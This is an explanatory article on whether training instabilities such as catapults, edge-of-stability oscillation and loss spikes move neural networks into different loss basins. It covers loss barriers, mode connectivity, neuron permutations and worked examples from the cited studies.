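# Do Training Instabilities Move Neural Networks into Different Solutions? Catapults, Edge-of-Stability Oscillation, Slingshots and Loss Spikes

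## How can one tell whether training has moved to a different solution?

Training a neural network means searching for weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, that give a low loss, which is a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are. The loss mostly falls during training, but now and then it jumps, sometimes to many times its previous value. Researchers call these events training instabilities. They include the catapult, a short burst of growing loss when the learning rate is too large for the starting point; the uneven descent at the edge of stability; the repeating late-training cycles called slingshots; and the abrupt loss spikes of large language model runs. Often the loss comes back down and the run continues. One cannot then tell from the loss curve alone whether the network resumed its old course or reached a different solution that it would not have found without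 the jump.

Telling whether a jump has moved training to a different solution requires a criterion for when two trained networks count as the same solution and a comparison run without the jump, both of which depend on some geometry.

### Steps, slopes and curvature

A network with a million weights corresponds to a point in a space of a million dimensions, and the loss gives every point in that space a height. The resulting surface is the loss landscape. Gradient descent crosses it by repeating one step, which subtracts a multiple of the gradient (the direction of steepest increase) from the weights:

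θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate. In practice, each step computes the gradient on a small random batch of training examples, which makes the gradient noisy. This is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

The gradient gives the slope of the loss, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how that slope changes as the weights change. The Hessian's eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upward most.

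Sharpness puts a ceiling on the learning rate, and a single weight x is enough to derive it. *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks* (2023) starts from the same case. Let the loss be L(x) = λx²/2, a parabola with curvature λ and its minimum at zero. The gradient is λx, so one step gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηλxₜ = (1 − ηλ)xₜ

Each step multiplies the error by (1 − ηλ). The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive curvature λ means λ < 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At λ = 19 the factor is −0.9, so a weight that starts at 1 goes to −0.9, 0.81, then −0.73, overshooting the minimum every time but landing a little closer. After fifty steps the error is about 0.005. At λ = 21 the factor is −1.1, so the weight goes to −1.1, 1.21, then −1.33. After fifty steps the error is about 117 and the loss is nearly 14,000 times its starting value.

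Near a minimum, a network behaves roughly like many such parabolas, one for each eigenvector, and the sharpest one crosses the limit first. On a true parabola the oscillation would then grow forever, but a network's curvature changes as the weights move, so the oscillation can carry them to a place where the same learning rate is stable again. Knowing that training has crossed 2/η is therefore not enough to tell where it will end. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) compares this to simulating a stiff spring with too large a time step, where the linear part of the force determines when the simulation becomes unstable and the nonlinear part determines what follows.

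Language models usually train with Adam, an optimizer that Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, or with a close relative of it. Adam replaces the plain gradient step with

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

where m̂ₜ is a running average of recent gradients, v̂ₜ is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In full, mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ and vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ², with gₜ the current gradient. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero: Adam divides mₜ by 1 − β₁ᵗ and vₜ by 1 − β₂ᵗ. Every operation applies to each weight separately, so each weight has its own effective learning rate, η/(√v̂ₜ + ε), and this rate drifts during training even if η stays fixed. A weight whose gradients have been small for a long time takes much larger steps, relative to its gradient, than one whose gradients have been large.

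### What counts as the same solution

Two training runs almost never end with identical weights, so the criterion has to tolerate some difference. The usual one looks at the straight line between the two end points. Take the weights θ_A and θ_B of two trained networks, blend them in various proportions α, and measure the loss of each blend without any further training. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the blended loss exceeds a straight-line interpolation of the two end losses:

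B = max over α from 0 to 1 of { L((1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B) − [(1 − α)L(θ_A) + αL(θ_B)] }

If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity. Here, a basin is a low-loss region in which trained networks are connected in this way. A basin hop is an event after which a run ends in a different basin from the one it would otherwise have reached.

Definitions of the barrier vary a little. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the plain average of the two end losses, on the condition that they are about equal. That condition can fail after an instability. Suppose one network ends at a loss of 0.1, the other at 0.5, and the loss rises evenly from one to the other. The averaged version gives a barrier of 0.2 even though there is no bump, while the interpolated version gives zero.

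The criterion requires a straight low-loss path because allowing curved ones would make practically every pair of good networks count as the same solution. Earlier work by Draxler, Garipov and others found that curved paths of almost constant loss join image classifiers trained from separate starting points.

Even where such a path exists, ordinary training may be very unlikely to follow it. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, built curved paths between separately trained image classifiers. The loss stayed flat along these paths, but its curvature rose sharply away from the ends. When they placed a network partway along a path and ran SGD while confining it to the path, the network drifted back to the nearer end, at one point even against a slight rise in loss. The drift was faster with smaller batches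 and larger learning rates, as expected if SGD noise pushes weights from high-curvature regions into low-curvature ones.

### When training commits to a basin

The standard way to measure how firmly a run is headed for one basin is instability analysis, which Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. "Instability" here means sensitivity to randomness, not jumps in the loss. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained each copy to the end with its own random data order and image augmentations. They then blended the weights of the two trained networks at 30 evenly spaced proportions and recorded how far the classification error rose above the two networks' average. They counted a rise below 2 percentage points as stable, and averaged over nine combinations of starting weights and data order.

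When the two copies were trained from random initialization, the error halfway between them rose to the level of random guessing for all but the smallest network. But every network became stable at some point early in training, as measured on test images.

| Network | Image dataset | Point from which copies end up connected |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | initialization |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 (1.5% of training) |
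| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 (3%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 (16%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 (20%) |

Frankle and colleagues tested whether copies made late in training appear stable only because they have less time to drift apart. On ResNet-20 and VGG-16, they gave every pair of copies a full-length training run, whatever the branching point, and restarted the learning-rate schedule. The results were indistinguishable from those obtained when late copies trained for less time. The results did depend on using test error to measure stability. When error was measured on the training images instead, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any branching point they tried.

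In *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024) branched a ResNet-20 at initialization and after 1, 2 and 15 epochs, and measured the error barrier between the copies throughout training. Copies branched at initialization had a wide barrier between them all through training. For copies branched after a few epochs, a lower barrier appeared within about 10 to 20 further epochs and then stayed. Copies branched after 15 epochs had hardly any barrier. A barrier can therefore take time to appear, so measuring right after a spike could miss it.

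Early in training, networks are sensitive to much smaller changes than a different data order. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a ResNet-20 on the same batches with the same augmentations, so that the only difference was a single nudge to the weights of one copy. At initialization, changing one weight was enough to produce a large barrier between the copies at the end of training. Nudges applied only 0.5% of the way through training led to much lower barriers, and by halfway only a very large nudge, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, still produced one.

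Together these findings indicate that an image classifier's basin is settled early in training. A move to another basin late in training would contradict that picture but not the measurements behind it, because Frankle and colleagues tested the ordinary noise of data order, and an instability can displace the weights much further. The halfway result of Kwok and colleagues even suggests that a sufficiently violent event could cause such a move.

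It is also unclear how far early commitment extends beyond image classifiers trained from scratch. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of the language model BERT on a question-answering task, the most heavily pretrained checkpoint gave the largest barriers, the reverse of what they saw with image models. Committing to a basin also doesn't fix a network's predictions. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) branched small character-level language models at various points in training, trained the branches on the same remaining data in different orders, and measured how much their final predictions disagreed. Sharing a fraction b/T of training removed about 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445 of the disagreement between fully independent runs. For branches made halfway through training, this is 63%, so more than a third of the disagreement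 remains with no instability involved.

### Four things an instability can do

Once the loss has settled again, the network may be back in the region it left. In that case, the final weights are where they would have been without the jump, apart from ordinary noise.

Training may also have moved along a connected valley. The end point then differs, perhaps by a lot, and its curvature may differ too, but no barrier separates it from where the run would otherwise have gone. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* illustrates this with a two-weight model that fits the product w₁w₂ to the target 1. Every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 is a perfect solution, and the curvature across this valley is w₁² + w₂². With a learning rate of η = 0.95, the stability limit is about 2.11. A run that starts near (1.6, 0.4), where the curvature is 2.74, exceeds this limit. Its loss jumps from 0.064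 to 0.66 within two steps, and the weights then settle further along the same curve, at a curvature of 2.01. The loss stays below 0.002 on a straight line between the valley floor at the old curvature and the valley floor at the new one, so there is almost no barrier between them.

A third possibility is arrival behind a barrier, which is the basin hop proper.

Finally, the network may end up computing a different function, with different predictions on the same inputs or different accuracy on unseen data. This can accompany any of the other three outcomes. Kwok and colleagues found that networks with no barrier between them still differed in their internal representations, which they attributed to linearly connected networks performing differently on individual examples. Networks that compute exactly the same function can also have a tall barrier between them, as with the reordered neurons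 discussed below.

Published accounts of spikes do not always distinguish a change in the network's behavior from the crossing of a loss barrier. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) suggests that spikes may mark transitions between basins, and sorts the spikes of a Transformer (the architecture behind language models) by how the training and test losses changed afterward. After some spikes, both losses resumed their decline. After others, the test loss improved, the test loss stalled while the training loss kept falling, or neither loss recovered. These outcomes are good evidence on whether the network's behavior changed, but they do not show whether it crossed a barrier.

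### Evidence that falls short

Distance travelled is easier to compute than a barrier, but a large distance does not by itself show that a barrier exists. Kiss and colleagues took a trained ResNet-20, sixteen times wider than standard, and moved its weights in a random direction. Accuracy barely changed up to the distance between two separately trained (and neuron-aligned) networks, though it dropped sharply when they went up to five times as far. *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) gives a reason to expect similar results. It constructs large flat regions around trained networks in which the outputs on a given dataset stay constant or nearly so. In one small network, the weights could move about 300 times further along the directions in such a region than along generic ones before the outputs changed noticeably.

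The relevant measure is distance weighted by curvature. Singh and colleagues derived an approximation for the barrier between two minima, which at the midpoint equals one eighth of the squared distance times the average curvature along the connecting line. The predicted barrier is 0.125 for two networks 10 units apart with an average curvature of 0.01, but 2.5 for two networks 1 unit apart with an average curvature of 20. Kwok and colleagues found that distance and barrier rise together among their small image classifiers, but they found little or no relation among fine-tuned language models. This matters because spikes cause the most worry in language models.

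A high loss during the spike also doesn't prove that training has moved to a different solution. The peak is the highest loss on the path training took, and it is often high because the weights were oscillating along one sharp direction. The barrier is measured along the line between the two end points. In the two-weight model, the loss peaked at 0.66 even though there was essentially no barrier between the end points.

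A full recovery in loss also doesn't show that the network returned to its earlier solution, though developers often rely on this check. *BioMatrix* (2026), a report on a model for biological sequences and text, compared validation loss before and after each prominent spike, found no meaningful degradation, and judged the spikes to be local perturbations. This is a sensible check for damage. But two networks trained from different random starting points also reach nearly equal losses, and they typically have a large barrier between them, so equal loss is compatible with all four outcomes.

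### Identical functions behind a barrier

The barrier is also an imperfect test, because the neurons within a layer have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the output unchanged, since the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) gives a short proof. Reordering the rows of one weight matrix with a permutation matrix P and the columns of the next with its transpose Pᵀ leaves the result unchanged, because PᵀP is the identity. A layer of d neurons therefore has d! equivalent arrangements, each at a different point in weight space.

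A network with two hidden neurons illustrates the problem. Let f(x) = max(0, u₁x) + max(0, u₂x). With (u₁, u₂) = (1, −1), the network computes the absolute value of x, because one neuron handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. Swapping the neurons gives (−1, 1), which computes the same function. Halfway between these settings, both weights are zero and the network outputs zero for every input. If the task is to compute absolute values, both settings solve it perfectly and the midpoint fails, so a barrier separates the two settings in weight space even though they compute the same function.

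The remedy is to reorder one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible and then measure the barrier again. Entezari and colleagues conjecture that most solutions would share one basin after the right reordering. The evidence so far varies by network. Kiss and colleagues report that large barriers remain after matching for ResNet-20 at its standard width and at twice that width. Matching is more complicated for transformers because their components have symmetries beyond the order of neurons, as *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) explains. A barrier that disappears after matching was an artifact of neuron order, but one that remains is harder to interpret because the matching algorithm may have missed the best order.

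The problem should be milder for copies branched from one checkpoint, since both start with their neurons in the same order. Kwok and colleagues found that matching neurons between their nudged copies did not lower the barriers at all, which they take as a sign that the copies had come to differ in function. A violent spike might still reorder neurons, so matching is worth trying there too.

### The decisive test

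A basin hop is defined relative to the solution the run would otherwise have reached, so testing for one requires a second run to find that solution.

To test whether a spike changes the solution, an experimenter can train two copies of the network from a checkpoint saved before the spike. Both copies start with the same weights and the same optimizer running averages, and they see the same data in the same order. The experimenter lets one copy spike and prevents the spike in the other, for instance by lowering its learning rate for a short stretch. Both copies then return to the same settings and train to the end. The experimenter can then measure the loss barrier between them, before and after matching neurons, and how often their predictions differ.

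As a control, a third sibling also avoids the spike by the same means but is trained on the data in a different order. The barrier between the two siblings that did not spike shows how much ordinary randomness separates them. If that barrier is near zero and the one between the spiked and unspiked siblings is large, the spike moved the network into another basin. If both are near zero, the network returned or moved along a valley. If both are large, the run had not yet settled into a basin when the siblings branched, so the separation cannot be attributed to the spike. The same comparison applies to predictions, though the results of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that the predictions of the two unspiked siblings will differ somewhat. A single pair can mislead, so the comparison needs to be repeated several times with new data orders.

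It is hard to choose a checkpoint from which a sibling run will avoid the spike. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026), a study of Adam's stability, picks its pre-spike checkpoints from the loss curve alone, at the lowest point before each rise, which keeps the experimenter from choosing one that favors a conclusion. But a checkpoint that close to the spike may be too late to prevent it. In one episode from the training of the language model family *K2-Horizon* (2026), five of the six restarted attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within four steps of it, and the team got past that point only after going back more than 3,000 steps. Skipping the batch that seems to trigger a spike is also unreliable. In the experiments of *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), skipping such batches only postponed the instability, which suggests that it came from the weights and the optimizer's state.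 Because a spike may only be delayed, the experimenter has to monitor a supposedly spike-free sibling until the end of the run.

Lowering the learning rate to prevent a spike changes the training path even if no spike was coming. A careful experimenter would therefore apply the same reduction during a calm stretch of another run and check that it creates no barrier there.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* still lists as an open problem whether loss spikes in language model pretraining are catapults, crossings of the stability limit or escapes from a basin. It proposes to classify them by the curvature and the update direction just before each spike, using public logs and checkpoints. This would take far less compute than training sibling runs to the end and could identify the mechanism, but only a sibling run can show where training would have gone without the spike.

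## What happens when the first learning rate is too large for the starting point?

The sharpness may already exceed 2/η at a network's random initial weights. The loss then often spikes and recovers. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) called this a catapult in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* and explained it with a model small enough to solve exactly.

### A run described by two numbers

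Their simplest model has one hidden layer of n neurons, no nonlinearity, and a single training example with input 1 and correct output 0. If the vector u holds the first layer's weights and v the second layer's, the output and the loss are

f = u·v/√n and L = f²/2

One step of gradient descent subtracts ηf v/√n from u and ηf u/√n from v. Multiplying out the new values of u·v and |u|² + |v|² gives two equations in which the individual weights no longer appear:

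fₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλₜ + η²fₜ²/n) fₜ

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + (ηfₜ²/n)(ηλₜ − 4)

Here λ = (|u|² + |v|²)/n. It measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the weights, and it equals the sharpness wherever the loss is zero. Both equations are exact. With many training examples, λ is replaced by the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel, a matrix with one row and one column per training example. The entry for two examples is large when a weight change that moves one example's output also moves the other's.

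If the network is wide and f starts near 1, the terms divided by n are tiny, so the update is approximately fₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ₀)fₜ, the same multiplication as on the parabola. If η is below 2/λ₀, f shrinks to zero before λ changes noticeably. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the lazy phase.

In the catapult phase, η lies between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀. The factor is then between −1 and −3, so f changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. After a number of steps proportional to log n, f² is comparable with n and the neglected terms start to matter. Because ηλ − 4 is negative, λ now decreases according to the second equation, and it decreases faster as f grows in magnitude. The error can shrink to zero only once λ is below 2/η. It can't grow forever, because that would eventually make λ negative, and λ is a sum of squares.

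When the learning rate η is above 4/λ₀, ηλ − 4 is positive, so growth in f raises λ. The larger λ makes f grow faster, and training diverges. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, later proved that almost every starting point in this kind of model has an exact critical learning rate. Training converges below that rate and fails above it. When the correct output is zero, their formula for the critical rate reduces to 4/λ₀.

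In a small example with η = 1, λ₀ = 3, f₀ = 1 and a width of 100, training is stable only if λ is below 2.

| Step | Output f | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 1 | −1.99 | 1.98 | 2.99 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 7.53 | 2.95 |
| 3 | −6.98 | 24.39 | 2.79 |
| 4 | 9.11 | 41.47 | 2.20 |
| 5 | −3.40 | 5.77 | 0.71 |
| 6 | −1.37 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| 10 | −0.43 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Over the first two steps, λ barely moves while the loss grows fifteenfold. The loss peaks at step 4, at 83 times its starting value. λ is still too high then, at 2.20, and without the f²/n term f would next be multiplied by −1.20 and the loss would keep growing. But f²/n has reached 0.83, so the factor is −0.37 and the loss falls. The large f also cuts λ to 0.71 in one step, after which the run converges and λ settles at about 0.18. A run from the same weights with η = 0.1 has no spike and ends with λ at 2.99.

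In this example, the catapult overshoots the limit of 2 at the edge of the stable region by a factor of eleven.

### Real networks

Since the model has no nonlinearity, Lewkowycz and colleagues treated its phases as predictions to test. They used plain SGD and squared-error loss to train a fully connected network on MNIST's handwritten digits and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10's small photographs. At learning rates below 2/λ₀, the measured λ hardly changed. At higher rates, the loss rose and fell again within ten steps, and λ ended below 2/η.

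The predicted upper limit of 4/λ₀ was less accurate. Networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, still trained at learning rates up to about 12/λ₀. Networks with the smoother tanh activation trained only up to about 4/λ₀. Lewkowycz and colleagues suspect that ReLU networks have a separate way of reducing curvature, but they leave the question open.

Newer theory suggests that the upper limit on the learning rate is the least general part of catapult theory. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that for some starting points of a very small classifier there is no upper limit. The first step raises the loss roughly in proportion to the learning rate η, and the second lowers it to a value exponentially small in η, however large η is. Catapult theory also predicts that, under the standard scaling of initial weights, the largest stable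 learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the network's width. Wide networks tolerate larger learning rates than this in practice, so *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) concludes that catapults alone can't explain their stability.

Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested whether the catapult phase gives better networks. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 12,000 steps each. Test accuracy was highest at learning rates above 2/λ₀ and close to 12/λ₀, and dropped sharply beyond that. Using the same number of steps favors large learning rates, because a small one leaves the network near its starting point. They therefore repeated the comparison with the number of steps inversely proportional to η, and finished every run at the same low learning rate to equalize the final gradient noise. Accuracy was still highest above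 2/λ₀. But under the same controls, a plain convolutional network's accuracy was flat up to the maximum learning rate and unrelated to curvature.

Even the Wide ResNet result is better evidence about large learning rates than about catapults. The spike lasts a few steps, while the learning rate stays high for thousands of steps afterward, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

### Many small catapults

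The loss spikes once in the model but repeatedly in ordinary SGD. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Catapults in SGD* that these repeated spikes are also catapults, because each batch has its own tangent kernel and therefore its own critical learning rate. A learning rate that is safe for the whole dataset can still be too large for a particular batch.

The first test used a learning rate that was too large for exactly one training example, and the loss spiked only on the steps that used that example. The second test covered every step on which the loss rose during training with batches of 32 from a small subset of CIFAR-10. In a shallow network, the learning rate exceeded the batch's critical value on 97% of those steps. In deeper fully connected and convolutional networks, it did so on 96% and 95% of them, respectively.

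Zhu and colleagues split the loss into the part along the tangent kernel's top eigenvectors and the part along all the others. With full-batch gradient descent, the spike appeared in the top five directions while the rest of the loss kept falling almost without interruption. With SGD, it appeared only in the top direction. At each SGD spike the kernel's largest eigenvalue dropped, and between spikes it mostly rose or stayed level. The loss can return to its previous value within a few steps of a large jump because most of what the network has learned lies in directions that the spike does not affect.

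*Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Gess and Heydecker, 2026) analyzes the linear model trained on one randomly drawn example per step. While f is small, a step on an example with input s multiplies f by 1 − ηλs². Whether f eventually explodes depends on the average of log |1 − ηλs²| over the examples. If that average is positive, a large spike is practically certain in a wide network.

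In one example, the inputs are 1 and 3, drawn with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, with η = 0.3 and λ = 4/3. Full-batch gradient descent is stable here because λ is below its limit of about 1.59. Under SGD, however, the two factors are 0.6 and −2.6, and the average logarithm of their absolute values is about 0.076. Because this average is positive, the loss spikes. Other data give the opposite result, with a spike under gradient descent and probably none under SGD.

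If the average is negative but at least one example has a factor below −1, a spike is possible but not certain. Its probability falls slowly, as a power of the width, and in one of their examples it is still about a quarter at a width of 10¹². They also prove that a large drop in λ without a large spike is exponentially unlikely, so spikes are essentially the only route to much flatter solutions in this model. Higher curvature doesn't always make spikes more likely. In the same example, they are more likely at λ = 3.14/η than at 3.95/η.

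Smaller batches vary more, so they should cause more catapults, and Zhu and colleagues found that they do. They also found that networks trained with smaller batches learned better features. To measure feature quality, they took the gradient of a network's prediction with respect to its input, which shows the input changes the network is most sensitive to, and averaged the outer product of this gradient with itself over the data. They then measured how closely this average aligned with the same quantity for the true function, or for a state-of-the-art model where the true function was unknown. On one synthetic task, reducing the batch size from 2,000 (the full dataset) to 5 raised the alignment from 0.81 to 0.95 and lowered the test loss from 0.74 to 0.42.

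As a control, they cut the learning rate to a twentieth of its value, which should prevent catapults, and batch size then made little difference to test performance. This suggests that catapults caused the difference, but a lower learning rate also weakens the effect of gradient noise, which could also explain the result. Their runs with full-batch gradient descent are better evidence because they have no batch noise. In those runs, test performance improved with each additional catapult they triggered by raising the learning rate. Catapults helped less when the target function varied along every input direction, so that there were no special features to find.

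### Momentum and warmup

Most practical runs use momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one and raises the stability limit to 2(1 + β)/η. Most also use warmup, in which the learning rate starts small and gradually increases. This lowers the stability limit until it reaches the network's sharpness, so any catapult happens a little later than in the model.

Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent with Polyak's Momentum Finds Flatter Minima via Large Catapults*, compared warmup with and without momentum. In a linear model whose coefficients are differences of squared weights, plain gradient descent went through a series of small spikes, and its sharpness stayed just below the falling limit. With momentum (β = 0.9), the sharpness dropped all at once to far below the final limit. Fully connected networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 also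 showed larger drops in sharpness with momentum, under both squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

The paper's explanation is that the oscillation pushes the weights toward lower sharpness, and momentum accumulates that push. Once the sharpness falls below the stability limit, plain gradient descent soon settles, but momentum keeps the weights oscillating and moving. The paper tests this on a two-weight ReLU network by switching between plain gradient descent and momentum when the sharpness crosses the limit. Using momentum only before the crossing reduced sharpness more than plain gradient descent did, and using it only after the crossing reduced sharpness further. Using momentum throughout gave the largest reduction, 3.89 times that of plain gradient descent. The learning rate for momentum was raised by a factor of 1.9 to match the two methods' stability limits,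 so the higher rate doesn't account for the difference. The flatter solutions did not always generalize better.

Language models have the same problem at the start of training. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models of 93 and 170 million parameters with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and cut warmup to 16 steps. The loss stalled near the end of warmup at every learning rate they tried, and larger rates produced taller spikes. Sharpness was very high just after the first update and then fell steeply. Over most of the range, the warmup length that gave the best final loss grew in proportion to the peak learning rate.

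Much of this early flattening seems to accompany the early fall in loss rather than result from catapults. *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (2025) followed a 70-million-parameter language model trained with SGD at several fixed learning rates. Sharpness first fell and then slowly rose, and the turning point came at the same loss for every learning rate. A catapult stops once the sharpness is below 2/η, so if catapults were causing the flattening, we would expect the loss at the turning point to depend on η.

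### A flatter minimum in the same basin

A catapult at initialization can only influence which minimum the run ends in, because the network hasn't yet reached a minimum it could be thrown out of. In the linear model, we can calculate exactly the loss barrier between such a run and an otherwise identical one whose learning rate is small enough to avoid the spike.

All zero-loss points of that model satisfy u·v = 0. Shrinking u and v toward zero together keeps the product at zero, so the solutions form one connected set, with a path through the origin between any two. Freeman and Bruna proved connectedness for two-layer linear networks more generally, as Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*. The general result requires some spare neurons. With a single hidden neuron and a target of 1, the solution curve w₁w₂ = 1 has two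 separate branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative.

The barrier, however, depends on the straight line between two solutions A and B. The products u_A·v_A and u_B·v_B are both zero, so only the cross terms survive along it:

f(α) = α(1 − α)(u_A·v_B + u_B·v_A)/√n

Suppose solution A has u = w and v = 0, and solution B has u = 0 and v = w, with |w|² = 300 and n = 100. Both have zero loss and λ = 3. Halfway along the straight line between them, f = 300/40 = 7.5 and the loss is 28. The solutions are equally flat and belong to the same connected set, but a tall barrier separates them along this line. Zhao and colleagues prove that such barriers can be arbitrarily high in a broad family of networks, including nonlinear ones, because enlarging one layer while shrinking the next moves the weights a long way without changing the output.

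The update rule for u and v multiplies the sum u + v by 1 − ηf/√n and the difference u − v by 1 + ηf/√n at each step. Their directions never change, except that a negative multiplier reverses one of them. At zero loss, the sum and the difference have equal length. So unless a reversal occurs, every learning rate that converges, with or without a catapult, leads to a point on the same ray from the origin, and the loss is zero all along that ray.

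In the worked example, a reversal would need |f| to exceed 10, but it peaks at 9.11. The catapult therefore ends on the same ray as the run with η = 0.1, with weights about a quarter as long. Its solution is more than sixteen times flatter, and the barrier between the two solutions is exactly zero. The barrier can also be zero with momentum. In the two-weight ReLU network of Phunyaphibarn and colleagues, the minima lie along a straight line, so no barrier separates the solution reached by their much larger catapult from the one reached by the smaller catapult.

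When λ₀ is raised slightly, to 3.5, and everything else is unchanged, f reaches −12.7 at step 3, which reverses u − v. Reversing u − v while keeping u + v swaps the two vectors, so the run ends with the two layers' weights exchanged, apart from scale. Its final λ is about 0.34. Halfway along the line from this solution to the one that a small learning rate finds, the loss is 3.7. The two solutions are therefore in different basins, although both networks compute the same function, much as with reordered neurons. Both this catapult and the previous one lower the curvature by a factor of ten or more, but only this one leads to another basin.

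Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, makes this choice between basins easier to see. Liang and Montúfar show that gradient descent on the penalized model, when it converges, reaches either the nearest minimum or the farthest. They guarantee that it reaches the nearest only for learning rates up to half the largest for which they guarantee convergence. Close to the limit of convergence, starting points arbitrarily near one another can go to opposite minima. In one of their examples, with two weights and a target of 0.5, the minima lie at about (0.55, 0.55) and (−0.55, −0.55). The loss is 0.08 at each and 0.125 at the origin between them, a barrier of 0.045. They also trained a three-layer ReLU network on two classes of CIFAR-10. At moderately large learning rates, its final sharpness stayed close to 2/η, as expected. At the largest ones, it varied erratically across almost the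 whole range below 2/η, so a larger learning rate no longer reliably gave a flatter solution.

In practical image classifiers, changing even one weight at initialization, or the data order from that point, can change which basin training reaches. A loss barrier between a network that went through a catapult and one trained from the same initialization with a small learning rate would therefore be little evidence that the catapult changed the basin. Lewkowycz and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues measured curvature, accuracy and features, not barriers.

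Lewkowycz and colleagues took a small ReLU network at step 10, when the catapult was over, and replaced it with its linear approximation around its weights at that step. For learning rates up to 4/λ₀, the approximation reached the same accuracy with further training as the network itself. This suggests that, at least in that range, the network settles near the weights it had when the catapult ended.

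## Does oscillation at the edge of stability change where training ends up?

A catapult at the start of training requires the sharpness to already be above the stability limit of 2/η. In many networks, the sharpness starts well below this limit and climbs to it during training. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) showed in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that the sharpness then hovers near 2/η. The loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer stretches. They called this regime the edge of stability.

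### The climb to the limit

The experiments used full-batch gradient descent, so batch noise could not have caused the oscillation. One network had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. With η = 2/600, a rate chosen to keep the sharpness below the limit, its sharpness rose almost throughout training. Cohen and colleagues call this rise progressive sharpening. With η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200, and the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction. The oscillation grew for about 215 steps before it was large enough to make the loss spike. The run did not diverge, and the loss kept falling, though unevenly.

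Convolutional networks and a Transformer trained on text behaved similarly. For some standard networks, training would take far more steps if it avoided the edge. In a VGG network trained on all of CIFAR-10, the sharpness climbed from 6.3 to about 2,228 along the gradient flow, which is the path that gradient descent would take with infinitely small steps. Staying below the limit throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and more than 16,600 steps, while training with a learning rate of 0.16 took 329 steps.

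Cohen and colleagues tested whether the learning rate was holding the sharpness down by letting a run settle at the edge with η = 2/200 and then cutting the rate to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new limit of 300.

The pattern has exceptions. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training, because the loss curves less once the predictions are confident. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026) found that at some learning rates the sharpness never rises above its starting value. The sharpness at the edge can also differ from 2/η. In *The Road Taken* (2026), Lee and Lee trained a network with plain gradient descent at five learning rates, and the median sharpness at the edge ranged from 0.90 times 2/η at the lowest rate to 1.62 times 2/η at the highest. With small batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at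 a predictable level, although larger learning rates still lower it.

Why progressive sharpening occurs is unknown, but there is a simple argument for why a long run must spend time near the limit. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, starts from an exact formula for the change in loss over one step of gradient descent:

L(θₜ₊₁) − L(θₜ) = −½|d|²(2/η − r)

Here d is the step and r is a weighted average of the curvature along it. Summing over a run shows that the average of r, weighted by squared step length, equals 2/η minus the ratio of twice the total loss drop to the sum of the squared step lengths. If η = 0.01, so that 2/η = 200, and the loss falls by 1 in total, the average curvature is 180 when the squared step lengths add up to 0.1 and 198 when they add up to 1. Because the loss can fall only a limited amount, a run that keeps moving must have an average curvature close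 to 2/η, while a run whose steps soon become tiny can stay below it. The formula does not explain what brings the sharpness back down when it rises above 2/η.

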